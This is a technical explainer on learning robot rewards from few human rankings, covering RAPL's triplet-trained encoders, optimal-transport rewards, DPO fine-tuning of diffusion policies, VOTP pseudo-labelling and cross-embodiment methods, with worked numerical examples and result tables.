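RAPL, short for Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning, uses human rankings to train the encoder for an optimal-transport reward. Direct reward prediction uses the same kind of rankings, but its network has to learn from them both which parts of an image matter and how to turn those parts into a reward. Tian and colleagues argue that this takes more rankings than an ordinary user will provide. RAPL computes the reward with a fixed formula, so it uses the rankings only to learn which features matter.

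*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It trains the encoder without human labels, by predicting how the state will change after an action, and uses preferences only to turn embeddings into rewards. The argument is that each person supplies few labels, some of them wrong, whereas the encoder can learn from everyone's recordings. However, the encoder needs recorded actions, and its training does not favour the features that a particular owner cares about.

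### Comparing an encoder with a person

An encoder's output is a list of numbers, and a person's idea of an orderly table is not, so it is hard to compare them directly. But both can be used to answer questions such as "Is video A more like video B or video C?" Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, based a definition of alignment on such questions, and Tian and colleagues adapted it to robot videos. The *triplet-based representation space* of an encoder φ (phi) is the set of all triplets of videos (i, j, k) for which

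distance from φ(i) to φ(j) < distance from φ(i) to φ(k)

Suppose video A shows the robot taking the detour around the espresso machine with its arm held high. In B, it takes the detour with its arm low, and in C, it goes straight past the machine with its arm high. Given this triplet, the owner would say A is more like B than C, but an encoder that mostly captures the arm would put A closer to C.

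The alignment between the encoder and the person is the share of such questions on which they agree. Three videos give three different questions, and 100 videos give 485,100. The *visual representation alignment problem* is to find the encoder whose answers most often match the person's. Nobody can solve it exactly, because the person's representation is hidden and the number of possible videos is infinite. RAPL therefore works from a small sample of triplets.

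There is some evidence that alignment with human judgements helps a model learn from little data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The most closely aligned models were much better than moderately aligned ones at learning new categories from a few examples. Models with very low alignment also beat the moderately aligned ones, so a model can learn quickly without representing images as people do. These tests involved categorizing still images, which is very different from learning rewards for robots.

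### How a ranked triplet trains the encoder

RAPL trains its encoder as follows:

1. Pick three videos at random and have the person rank them from best to worst. Call them i, j and k. The best one, i, is the *anchor*.
2. Run every frame of all three videos through the encoder.
3. Compute the OT cost between the anchor and j, and between the anchor and k. These are the distances d(i, j) and d(i, k).
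4. Put the two distances into the formula below, which gives the probability that j is more like the anchor than k is.
5. Adjust the encoder to reduce the same loss as in T-REX, the negative logarithm of this probability.

probability = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the negative distance in place of the return. With distances of 0.5 and 1.5, the two exponentials are 0.61 and 0.22, so the probability is 0.61 / 0.83, or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the distances raises the loss to 1.31.

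The three videos of the detour show how this affects the features. The owner ranks A first, B second and C last, without having to mention arms or machines. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for the height of the arm and one for closeness to the machine, and both stay constant throughout each video. A and B differ only in the arm, and A and C only in closeness to the machine. An encoder that gives the arm a weight of 1.5 and the machine a weight of 0.5 produces a distance of 1.5 between A and B, a distance of 0.5 between A and C, and a loss of 1.31. Training reduces the loss by shrinking the arm's weight and increasing the machine's. Once the weights have swapped, the loss is 0.31.

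Tian and colleagues used the rankings to adjust only the last layer of ResNet-18, which turns 512 numbers into 32 and has about 16,000 weights. If the 512 numbers contain no information about the objects in the scene, training this layer on rankings cannot recover it.

### Does "better" mean "more similar"?

The person in step 1 says only which videos are better. From this, RAPL infers that the second-best video is more similar to the best one than the worst video is, which is an extra assumption that can be wrong.

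Treating a preference ranking as a similarity triplet can be justified under the *ideal point model*, which dates from 1950 and assumes that each person has an ideal item in mind and prefers whatever is closer to it. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) describes a preference as a similarity triplet in which the ideal item is unknown. If the ideal is known, preferences become ordinary similarity triplets. RAPL in effect assumes that the best of the three videos is the ideal.

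Suppose the owner's reward is minus 2 for each pass too close to the espresso machine and minus 1 for each cup left on the table. Of the four videos below, the first is perfect and the other three are bad for different reasons.

| Video | Passes too close | Cups left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| R | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| S | 0 | 5 | −5 |

If the owner ranks P, R and S, the assumption holds. By the owner's penalties, R is 4 units from P and S is 5 units away. R and S have nothing in common except being bad, but this isn't a problem because the loss never compares them with each other.

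The assumption fails for the triplet Q, R and S. Q is the best of the three, but it shares a flaw with S. By the owner's penalties, S is 2 units from Q and R is 7 units away, yet RAPL trains the encoder to put R closer to Q. The encoder can satisfy this ranking by merging the two flaws into a single measure of badness, which puts R 1 unit from Q and S 2 units away. This embedding may still produce a usable reward for this owner, but it would be much less useful if the owner sold the espresso machine and cared only about cups.

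Flawed anchors are probably common. Tian and colleagues drew triplets at random from videos whose rewards were spread roughly evenly. The best of three such videos falls in the top tenth of the reward range only 27% of the time. One remedy would be to use a known good video as the anchor in every triplet, since RAPL already needs some good videos for its reward.

RAPL relies heavily on this assumption because the rankings alone contain little information. Wang and colleagues studied distances that give some features more weight than others. They proved that if the ideal is unknown, the items have no special structure, and each person answers no more comparisons than there are numbers in an item's description, the answers are compatible with every possible set of weights. Adding more people doesn't help, because each has another unknown ideal. RAPL's main experiments used 150 triplets. Even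 at three comparisons per triplet, that is 450 comparisons, fewer than the 512 numbers that enter the last layer. The theorem concerns single items instead of videos, so it doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that RAPL succeeds because it assumes an ideal and because images of one tabletop vary in only a few ways. Wang and colleagues show that such limited variation can make it possible to learn the weights.

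### Asking about similarity directly

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead showed people three robot motions and asked which two were most alike. The answers do not depend on what a person currently wants, so an encoder trained on them can be reused for several owners, or for one owner whose wishes change.

In simulation, Bobu and colleagues compared this similarity encoder with encoders trained on preferences, using each to learn 20 new preferences. With a robot arm carrying a cup near a laptop and a person, the similarity encoder was no better than chance with 100 queries but did best with 1,000. Encoders trained on preferences often did worse than an untrained, random encoder because they had learned features that happened to correlate with the old preferences. RAPL's encoder may therefore work poorly if reused for another owner. The result is weaker evidence about RAPL itself,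 which uses the encoder for the same preference that trained it. Bobu and colleagues also used positions and angles as inputs, not images.

Ten people then answered 100 similarity queries each about a simpler version of the arm task. The resulting encoder predicted the features that mattered about twice as well as a random one. Some participants struggled when the motions differed in two important ways at once, and Bobu and colleagues expect preference queries to have the same problem. Ranking three videos like Q, R and S is also hard, because a person has to decide how many cups a near miss is worth.

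### From the encoder to a reward

RAPL freezes the encoder after training. Each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the OT cost of matching the robot's video to an expert's. Tian and colleagues used ten expert videos. After each attempt, the software computes the OT cost for each one and uses the video with the lowest cost, so a robot that passes the machine on the left does not lose reward because some experts passed on the right.

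Someone therefore has to supply videos of the task done well, in addition to the rankings. These videos may come from the ones already ranked, if some of those are good enough.

Because RAPL rewards the robot for matching expert videos, its reward peaks at zero when the robot matches an expert and gives no credit for doing better. T-REX, by contrast, can learn from poor demonstrations that six cups in the bin would be better than three. But RAPL's limit also offers some protection against strange images that no video contained. Direct reward prediction may extrapolate to a very high reward for such an image, while RAPL gives a high reward only if the image's embedding is close to an expert's, which could still happen by accident.

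### Avoiding and grouping in a simple simulation

The first tests used two tasks in X-MAGICAL, the 2D sweeping simulation from the XIRL experiments. The avoiding task uses the reward from the table-clearing example, with its penalty for coming too close to the forbidden zone. In the grouping task, the robot has to push two objects to the goal together, and the true reward is

reward = −(distance from the farther object to the goal) − (distance between the objects)

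Suppose the objects are side by side, 1 unit apart and 3 units from the goal, for a reward of −4. Pushing both halfway to the goal raises the reward to −2.5. Pushing only one, all the way to the goal, lowers it to about −6.2. The two moves cover the same total distance, so a score based only on total progress would be the same for both.

Tian and colleagues compared RAPL with the true reward, direct reward prediction and cycle-consistency, which is the training method behind XIRL. RAPL and direct reward prediction learned from the same 150 ranked triplets, while cycle-consistency learned from 500 demonstrations. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the task with a high true reward.

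RAPL succeeded in about 80% of attempts at avoiding and 60% at grouping, roughly the same as training on the true reward. At avoiding, it reached 70% after 10 rounds of training, while training on the true reward took 100. Direct reward prediction was competitive in these simple scenes, though it gave somewhat too much reward to some bad videos. Cycle-consistency gave high rewards to videos where the robot made progress but broke the owner's rule, as one would expect from the example of the straight route past the espresso machine.

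Tian and colleagues also removed the grouping preference, so that only progress mattered. RAPL, still with 150 rankings, ended with about the same success rate as cycle-consistency with 500 demonstrations, and it trained more steadily. RAPL can therefore learn progress from rankings too, at least in a simulation this simple.

As in the XIRL tests, only the reward came from images, and the policy received exact positions. This allows a fair comparison of rewards, but a robot in a kitchen would also have to use images to choose its actions.

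### Grouping blocks with a robot arm

The main test was the grouping task in a more realistic physics simulator, with a Franka, a robot arm common in research laboratories. RAPL again used 150 triplets and reached a success rate of about 70%, close to that of the true reward. None of the other learned rewards got much above 10% with the same amount of training.

Five of these other rewards also used optimal transport and differed from RAPL in the encoder:

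- ResNet-18 trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs;
- R3M, a ResNet-18 trained on the first-person videos of Ego4D to bring neighbouring frames together and match videos to descriptions in words;
- MVP, a larger network trained on Ego4D to fill in hidden parts of images;
- MVP with further training on images of the task;
- an encoder trained by cycle-consistency on 500 demonstrations of the task.

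The ImageNet encoder is the most informative comparison because RAPL started from the same network, so the large difference in success must come mostly from the rankings. A general-purpose encoder and optimal transport were not enough, and neither were more images of the right table.

Tian and colleagues suggest a different reason for each failure. MVP is trained to reproduce pixels, most of which have nothing to do with how the owner wants the blocks moved. The cycle-consistency encoder captures progress towards the final picture, so the robot earns reward for pushing one block ahead of the other.

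The couplings show the same thing. When Tian and colleagues used RAPL's encoder to match a good video to an expert's, most of the coupling's weight lay along the diagonal, so each stage of one video was matched to the same stage of the other. For a bad video, the weight was spread evenly because no frame matched much better than any other. With MVP and cycle-consistency, the weight was diffuse for both good and bad videos.

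They also measured how well each learned reward followed the true reward over the course of a video, using *Spearman's correlation* averaged over 100 videos. Spearman's correlation compares the order of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed.

| Reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
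| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| OT with fine-tuned MVP | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| OT with R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| OT with ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| OT with MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

RAPL's correlations are the highest but far from perfect. A reward with a correlation of 0.59 was enough to train a policy about as good as one trained on the true reward, while a reward with a correlation of 0.38 led to almost no successes. The correlation also measures only how well a reward orders the frames within a video, so it would not reveal a reward that rose and fell at the right moments but gave a bad video a higher total than a good one.

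The clutter task tested whether RAPL could ignore colour, which was conspicuous but irrelevant. The table held two rectangular blocks and four cubes in several colours, including the goal's colour. The robot had to bring the rectangular blocks to the goal together and leave the cubes alone. It had to grasp one block and use it to push the other, because the bare gripper could not push them steadily. RAPL succeeded in about 65% of attempts, again close to the success rate with the true reward. The other learned rewards succeeded in roughly 10% or less.

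### Why direct reward prediction failed

When trained on the same number of rankings, direct reward prediction did reasonably well in X-MAGICAL but badly with the Franka arm. Tian and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning had worked as intended even with the arm. After 350 rounds, the policy earned a high learned reward while its true success rate was still close to zero, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

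Tian and colleagues then mapped which parts of the image contributed most to each embedding. The embedding from direct reward prediction often depended most on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL's depended most on the blocks, the places where the robot touched them, and the goal.

Doubling the data for direct reward prediction to 300 rankings shifted the emphasis somewhat towards the blocks, though the arm still counted heavily, and the policy improved slightly. Tian and colleagues report that RAPL, with half as many rankings, still outperformed direct reward prediction "by 75%". This must be a relative difference, since RAPL's success rate was about 70%. Direct reward prediction's success rate would be 40% if RAPL was 75% better, or about 18% if direct reward prediction was 75% worse. The lower figure fits better with a slight improvement from the earlier rate of 10% or less.

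RAPL itself worked with far fewer rankings. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the original paper, reports success rates for four amounts of data on the Franka grouping task.

| Ranked triplets | RAPL's success rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

With a sixth of the rankings, RAPL kept almost two-thirds of its success rate. This is strong evidence that the combined method needs few rankings. It is weaker evidence that rankings are better used to train an encoder, because RAPL also had ten expert videos and direct reward prediction had none. The experiments did not separate these two advantages by testing the embedding learned by direct reward prediction in an OT reward with the same expert videos. If that worked as well as RAPL, it would show that RAPL's advantage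 came from the expert videos and not from the triplet loss.

### Rankings from a simulated person

All the rankings in these simulations came from a program with access to the true reward. This let the researchers test many different amounts of data and check the learned rewards against the true one. It also made the task easier, because the program could compare a near miss with a scattered pair of blocks to several decimal places. Tian and colleagues needed the true reward to choose videos whose rewards were spread evenly, too, and an owner with only a collection of recordings would not have it.

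*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of about 25% among human labellers, and earlier findings that wrong labels in 10% of cases can seriously harm reinforcement learning. Like RAPL, the paper's method, SARA, uses similarity as the reward, but it sorts recordings into a preferred and a non-preferred set instead of using pairwise rankings. It trains an encoder to tell the two sets apart, summarises the preferred set as one embedding, and rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles it. A few mislabelled recordings make little difference to this embedding.

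In Rajaram and colleagues' tests, SARA's results stayed stable as the share of wrong labels rose from 0 to 20%, while some other methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. SARA learned from states and actions instead of video, so these numbers do not apply to RAPL, but they suggest that a reward based on similarity can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels. RAPL is more vulnerable to them because its loss depends on the order within each triplet, and Tian and colleagues leave robustness to noisy feedback for future work. The extended version includes a first test with real people on a physical robot arm.

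### Using the reward on another robot

If the encoder captures the blocks and not the arm, its reward should also work for a different arm. Tian and colleagues tested this by training on videos of one body, then using the reward to train a policy for another without further rankings.

In X-MAGICAL, all the ranked videos showed a short stick. The reward then trained a gripper to avoid the forbidden zone and a medium stick to group objects. Both results were close to those of the true reward, while the other learned rewards rarely got above zero. The medium stick succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the short one. A longer stick is better at keeping two objects together, and the reward let the medium stick use that advantage, which a policy that copied the short stick's movements might not have done.

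The harder transfer was from the Franka to a Kuka, an arm with a different shape and appearance. RAPL again came close to the true reward on the grouping task, although its correlation with that reward fell from 0.59 to 0.47. In the example Tian and colleagues show, the expert video was also of the Franka, so the OT comparison had to match images of one arm to images of another. It still matched the stages of a good video in order and found no clear match for a bad one.

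This is better evidence than the attention maps that the rankings had made the arm less important to the encoder. But both robots were single arms pushing the same blocks on the same simulated table, and a human hand would differ much more in how it looks and moves. The encoder also learned from only one body at a time. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) trained on three bodies and found that ranked triplets did poorly, though they used a simpler distance instead of optimal transport.

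## Making many training comparisons from a few human rankings

In RAPL's simulated experiments, a program produced the rankings, so they took no human time. Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 human rankings for one task on a physical robot takes about a day. If that is an eight-hour day, each ranking takes more than two minutes, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only a few seconds to compare a pair of short clips. Few owners would spend a day ranking for every task they wanted a robot to do.

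Software can reduce the human work by producing most of the rankings. A person judges a few videos, and the software uses those judgements to label many more. These *pseudo-labels*, or synthetic rankings, contain no new human judgement, so they are only as good as the rule used to derive them.

### From 20 human rankings to 200 synthetic ones

For their hardware tests, Tian and colleagues started with a robot arm that could already do three tasks. They recorded 100 demonstrations per task, which showed several ways of doing it, and trained a *diffusion policy* to copy them. Such a policy starts from random motor commands and removes the noise in steps until a plausible movement remains. Because it had copied good and bad habits alike, it often did the task in a way the owner disliked. The owner's preferences were:

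- **Chips:** hold the bag by its edges, because squeezing the middle may crush the chips.
- **Cup:** lift it by the handle without touching the inside, which would contaminate the water.
- **Fork:** pick it up by the handle, not the tines, and place it gently in a bowl instead of dropping it.

The procedure for each task was as follows:

1. Run the policy from varied starting positions and record videos of the results.
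2. Have the owner rank 20 sets of these videos, and train RAPL's encoder on the rankings with the triplet loss.
3. Score the robot's videos with RAPL's optimal-transport reward.
4. Turn the scores into 200 synthetic rankings.
5. Adjust the policy to fit these rankings.

Reinforcement learning is the usual choice for the last step, but it needs a great deal of practice, and soft objects such as a bag of chips are hard to simulate. Tian and colleagues instead used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no further practice but does need many rankings.

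### How direct preference optimisation works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO for language models. The standard method at the time was to learn a reward from rankings and then use reinforcement learning to maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

The reference policy is the policy before fine-tuning, and β (beta) sets how strongly the new policy must stay close to it. This problem has an exact solution:

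new probability of an action = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy grips the chip bag by the edge 20% of the time and by the middle 80% of the time, the reward is 1 for the edge and 0 for the middle, and β is 1. The formula gives 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for the edge and 0.8 for the middle. Dividing both by their sum gives new probabilities of about 40% and 60%. A smaller β would move the policy further from the reference.

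Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around, so that the probabilities give the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

Z is hard to calculate, but it is the same for any two actions in the same situation, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. Z therefore cancels. In the example, the logarithms are about 0.7 for the edge and −0.3 for the middle, and their difference is 1, the same as the original difference in reward. This means that a policy's probabilities already imply a reward, and one can fit them to the rankings without training a separate reward network. The loss for each ranked pair is

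loss = −log σ(β × log(π(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁺)) − β × log(π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻)))

Here a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the other action, π and π_ref are the actions' probabilities under the new and reference policies, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Before fine-tuning, both ratios are 1, so the predicted probability of the human choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With the new probabilities in the example, the predicted probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

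Each training step makes the preferred action more probable and the other less probable. The step is larger when the policy disagrees with the label. For the same β, a pair has a weight of 0.27 when the policy agrees with the label by a margin of 1, and 0.73 when it disagrees by the same margin. This speeds up learning from correct labels, but it also gives wrong labels more effect once the policy has learned the right behaviour.

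DPO needs the actions in both attempts. These were available in RAPL's hardware tests because the robot had made the attempts itself and could record its commands. The reward came from images alone, but the full procedure still needed actions for the demonstrations and the fine-tuning.

Calculating the exact probability of a movement under a diffusion policy is impractical because many sequences of noise can lead to the same movement. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes a common approximation, Diffusion-DPO. It adds noise to a recorded movement, has the new policy and the reference policy predict that noise, and uses their errors in place of the probabilities. The loss falls when the new policy's error, relative to the reference policy's, shrinks on the preferred movement or grows on the other one.

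DPO may not be the best choice for robots. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, taught physical robot arms to fold garments in a preferred way, using 60 demonstrations of that fold and 60 of a fold the user did not want. They tested nine combinations of garment and fold, with ten attempts each, and scored a complete, correct sequence as 1. DPO averaged 0.55, no better than the 0.56 from training on the preferred demonstrations alone. KTO, which labels each demonstration as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, averaged 0.66. Their own method, which also gives more weight to good and bad demonstrations that look alike, averaged 0.69.

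### What the fivefold saving compares

Tian and colleagues tested each fine-tuned policy from 15 starting arrangements per task. Each time, the policy proposed 100 movements, software grouped them into four kinds, and the robot carried out the most likely kind. The owner then judged the result good or bad. The table shows the share of good results.

| Source of the rankings for DPO | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
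|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Human labels used directly | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| OT with cycle-consistency encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| OT with R3M | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| OT with MVP | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning with RAPL, which used 20 human rankings, and fine-tuning with 100 human labels both averaged 0.67. The claim that RAPL needs five times less human data is based on this result, so it compares RAPL with labelling DPO's training data by hand, not with another way of learning a reward. Direct reward prediction averaged 0.5 with three times as many rankings as RAPL, and with the same 20 rankings it was no better on average than no fine-tuning.

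The fivefold figure is rough. With 15 attempts per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts. The experiment did not test fewer than 100 human labels, so 50 might have worked as well. RAPL also trains on ranked triplets, each containing three pairwise comparisons, while DPO trains on pairs. If the 100 human labels were single pairs, RAPL used up to 60 comparisons where the alternative used 100, a much smaller saving. The test also counts only the most likely kind of movement, so a policy that still proposed crushing the bag 40% of the time could get a perfect score.

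Still, the gap between RAPL and direct reward prediction with the same 20 rankings is large, and it appears in all three tasks. This result, based on a real person's judgements, supports the simulated finding that RAPL can learn from few rankings. As in the simulations, RAPL also had a good video to compare with.

### VOTP: passing labels from clip to clip

Unlike RAPL, which uses its few rankings to change the encoder, VOTP leaves the encoder as it is. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) present VOTP in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The method uses a *video foundation model*, a network already trained on a large and varied collection of videos. This model, S3D, learned from clips of everyday human activities. It turns a whole clip into one embedding, which can capture movement as well as appearance.

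VOTP then uses optimal transport to match whole clips with each other, whereas RAPL matches frames. Suppose a person has compared ten pairs of clips, giving ten winners and ten losers, and the software has to decide which of two new clips, X and Y, is better. Each of the 20 labelled clips carries 1/20 of the total weight, and X and Y each receive half. The coupling distributes the weight so that the total distance between matched clips is as low as possible, which tends to match labelled clips with the new clip they resemble.

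For every labelled pair, VOTP's formula compares two possibilities: the winner matches X and the loser matches Y, or the reverse. The published experiments labelled one new pair at a time, and in that case the formula simplifies to

score = (share of the winners' weight sent to X) − (share of the losers' weight sent to X)

If eight winners and two losers go to X, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and X is labelled "better". If the score were negative, Y would get that label. VOTP discards pairs whose scores are too close to zero, using a threshold between 0.15 and 0.45 in simulation and 0.6 on a physical robot.

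The simplified formula ignores which winner beat which loser, so a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as much as an excellent clip that beat a good one.

Optimal transport may be useful here because it splits the weight evenly between X and Y. If X looks more like every labelled clip than Y does, perhaps because of the camera angle, a simple similarity vote may be uninformative. Optimal transport must still send half the weight to Y, so its result depends on how much more each labelled clip resembles X than Y. Luu and colleagues tried three simpler rules: copying the label of the most similar pair, comparing each new clip with the average winner and average loser, and taking a vote weighted by similarity. VOTP gave better and more stable results than all three.

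After labelling, VOTP trains an ordinary reward network on both the human labels and the pseudo-labels, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This network takes states and actions as inputs, so only the labelling step works from video alone. The network scores every step in a set of recorded attempts, and IQL, the offline learning algorithm from the earlier OT comparisons, trains a policy on the scored attempts.

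### How far ten labels go

Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on four sets of recordings of hopping or walking bodies and four Meta-World manipulation tasks. Each test began with ten labelled pairs. VOTP could also use 10,000 unlabelled pairs for the moving bodies and 50,000 for manipulation. For most tasks, a program assigned the ten labels using the true reward.

The table gives average scores for the locomotion tasks, where 100 is expert performance, and average success rates for the manipulation tasks. These averages were recalculated from the individual task results because some of the paper's printed averages do not match those results.

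| Reward used to train the policy | Moving bodies | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 94 | 71% |
| Zero for every step | 50 | 51% |
| Learned from 10 labels | 65 | 31% |
| 10 labels and SURF's pseudo-labels | 61 | 49% |
| 10 labels and VOTP's pseudo-labels | 93 | 68% |
| 10 labels and correct labels for the other pairs | 92 | 73% |

VOTP comes close to the results with correct labels for every pair. On the manipulation tasks, though, IQL can succeed half the time even with zero reward, because it favours actions that resemble those in the recordings. The robot did worse than that with a reward learned from ten labels alone. VOTP improved on the ten-label reward by 37 percentage points, but on zero reward by only 16. For the moving bodies, its gain over zero reward was much larger, at 42 points.

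Without pseudo-labels, reward learning needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward for the moving bodies, and about 1,000 for manipulation. VOTP with ten labels opened a door in 84% of attempts, compared with 79% when training used the true reward. The best other method overall was LiRE, which arranges the labelled clips in a ranked list. It averaged 85 for the moving bodies and 64% for manipulation.

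Video encoders generally gave better results than the image encoders R3M and CLIP, especially for walking and opening a door. The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance made almost no difference. Raising the threshold usually helped because it removed doubtful labels, but a very high threshold left too few labels. Luu and colleagues also changed the lighting, textures or background in the unlabelled videos while leaving the labelled ones alone. Success rates on two manipulation tasks stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% in the original scenes.

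Seven of the tests were repeated with labels from people, including four participants without a robotics background. The average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. Most of that drop came from two walking datasets, and the manipulation results hardly changed.

For tests on a physical arm, a person labelled five pairs for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The policies learned from 40 to 50 recordings per task, about half of them successful. VOTP succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the banana and seven of ten with the drawer, compared with five of ten on each task for the reward learned without pseudo-labels. Ten attempts per task are too few to establish the size of the gain, but it may have arisen because the reward without pseudo-labels gave high scores to part of a failed attempt, while VOTP's separated failure from success.

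### How mistakes spread

Pseudo-labels can make a learning system more confident in its own mistakes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that an image classifier trained on its own predictions overfits to the wrong ones, a problem called *confirmation bias*. *SURF* (2022) uses a similar method for rewards. Its reward network labels new pairs, then trains only on the labels with high confidence. *LEASE* (2024) also takes the network's uncertainty into account. But a network trained on ten labels can be confident and wrong. On one hopping dataset, SURF's pseudo-labels lowered the score from 37 to 9, and Luu and colleagues suspect confirmation bias was the cause.

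VOTP avoids this loop because its encoder never trains on the pseudo-labels. It also limits the damage from a single human error. With ten labelled pairs, reversing one label changes any score by at most 0.2. Reversing an accepted pseudo-label takes a change of at least 0.3, even with the lowest threshold, because the score must cross both the positive and negative thresholds. One error can still push some doubtful pairs over the threshold in the wrong direction, and several errors can do more damage.

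The threshold offers less protection when the video model fails to capture what matters for the task. Luu and colleagues measured the accuracy of VOTP's pseudo-labels on seven tasks. It was at least 90% on six of them, but only 67% on sweeping a puck into a hole. The policy for that task still succeeded 58% of the time, almost the same as with correct labels. But a policy trained on zero reward succeeded 47% of the time, so this result does not show that the errors were harmless.

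An error in the human rankings affects RAPL's encoder and, through it, every synthetic ranking. If the arm happened to approach from the left in most of the videos where it held the chip bag properly, an encoder trained on only 20 rankings might learn to represent the direction of approach instead of the grip. The reward would then favour approaches from the left in all 200 synthetic rankings, and generating 2,000 would only repeat the mistake. RAPL has no threshold for discarding doubtful rankings, and Tian and colleagues did not measure how many of the 200 were correct.

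Errors of this kind are harder to correct than random ones. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) reversed some of the labels used to fine-tune diffusion policies in simulation. Their method requires the policy to agree with only a chosen share of the labels, so it can ignore some of them. Ordinary DPO did about as well when all the labels were correct, but got worse as the share of wrong labels rose. In a task of steering past obstacles on the left, RoDiF followed the preference in 88% of attempts with correct labels and 84% with 30% of the labels reversed. For this task, the researchers adjusted the chosen share to the known error rate, which an ordinary user would not know.

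RoDiF works best when the errors are inconsistent with one another, so that no sensible policy can satisfy them all. If a flawed reward always prefers approaches from the left, a policy that always approaches from the left agrees with every label, so nothing in the labels would lead RoDiF to reject that policy. Checking a sample of the synthetic rankings with the owner would find such a mistake more directly, and would take far less time than labelling all 200.

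Reusing labels from other tasks could save more human time, but it adds another source of error. *Zero-Shot Cross-Task Preference Alignment for Offline RL via Optimal Transport* matches attempts at a new task to labelled attempts at an old one, so the new task needs no human labels. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) has a similar aim and uses named preferences about how a robot should do a task. Both depend on the old preference having a clear counterpart in the new task. For example, "hold it by the edges" might carry over from a bag of chips to a bag of bread, but not to a cup.

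The safer choice between RAPL and VOTP probably depends on the preference. VOTP's tests mostly concerned whether a robot moved well or completed a task, which a general video model can often detect. Nobody appears to have tested its labels on a finer preference, such as where to hold a bag. In RAPL's hardware tests, rewards based on two general image encoders matched such preferences poorly, and training the encoder on 20 rankings helped a great deal.

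## Learning from videos of mixed quality and different bodies

Most of the evidence that human rankings should shape the encoder comes from Tian and colleagues, who developed RAPL and trained each encoder on videos of a single body. Mattson and colleagues tested the idea under harder conditions. Their training videos, which they call *mixed-quality, mixed-embodiment* data, show several bodies and many failed attempts, and they use the learned reward to train a body that appears in none of the videos. Daniel Brown, one of the three researchers, had earlier led the work on T-REX.

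### Why failed videos break XIRL

XIRL is the natural starting point because Zakka and colleagues designed it to transfer a reward from one body to another. But it assumes that every video ends in success, and failed videos cause two problems.

The first problem arises in training the encoder. Cycle-consistency matches a frame to one in another video and back again, which works only if both videos pass through the same stages. Suppose one video, with frames 0 to 10, shows all three blocks going into the zone, and another shows only one. An accurate encoder would match frame 10 of the successful video to the last frame of the failed one, and match that back to the moment when the first block went in, say frame 4. The loss is then (4 − 10)², or 36. The encoder can reduce it by giving the last frames of both videos almost the same embedding, which makes the failure look like a success.

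The second problem is the goal embedding, which XIRL calculates by averaging the embeddings of the videos' final frames. Suppose four videos end with 0, 1, 2 and 3 blocks in the zone, and the embedding is the number of blocks. The average is 1.5, so XIRL's reward, before scaling, is −2.25 for both three blocks and none. The agent would get the highest reward by stopping at one or two blocks.

Mattson and colleagues avoid the second problem by assuming that someone can supply images of the finished task. These images can come from clumsy attempts that eventually reach the goal. Solving the first problem requires some information about which videos are better, and they studied four ways of using it.

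### Four ways to use judgements of quality

**X-RLHF** learns to predict reward directly across different bodies, using human comparisons that can pair a video of a gripper with one of a stick. It needs neither goal images nor videos of successful attempts.

**XPrefs** uses the same comparisons but keeps XIRL's form of reward. If φ(s) is a frame's embedding and g is the goal embedding, then

reward = −‖φ(s) − g‖²

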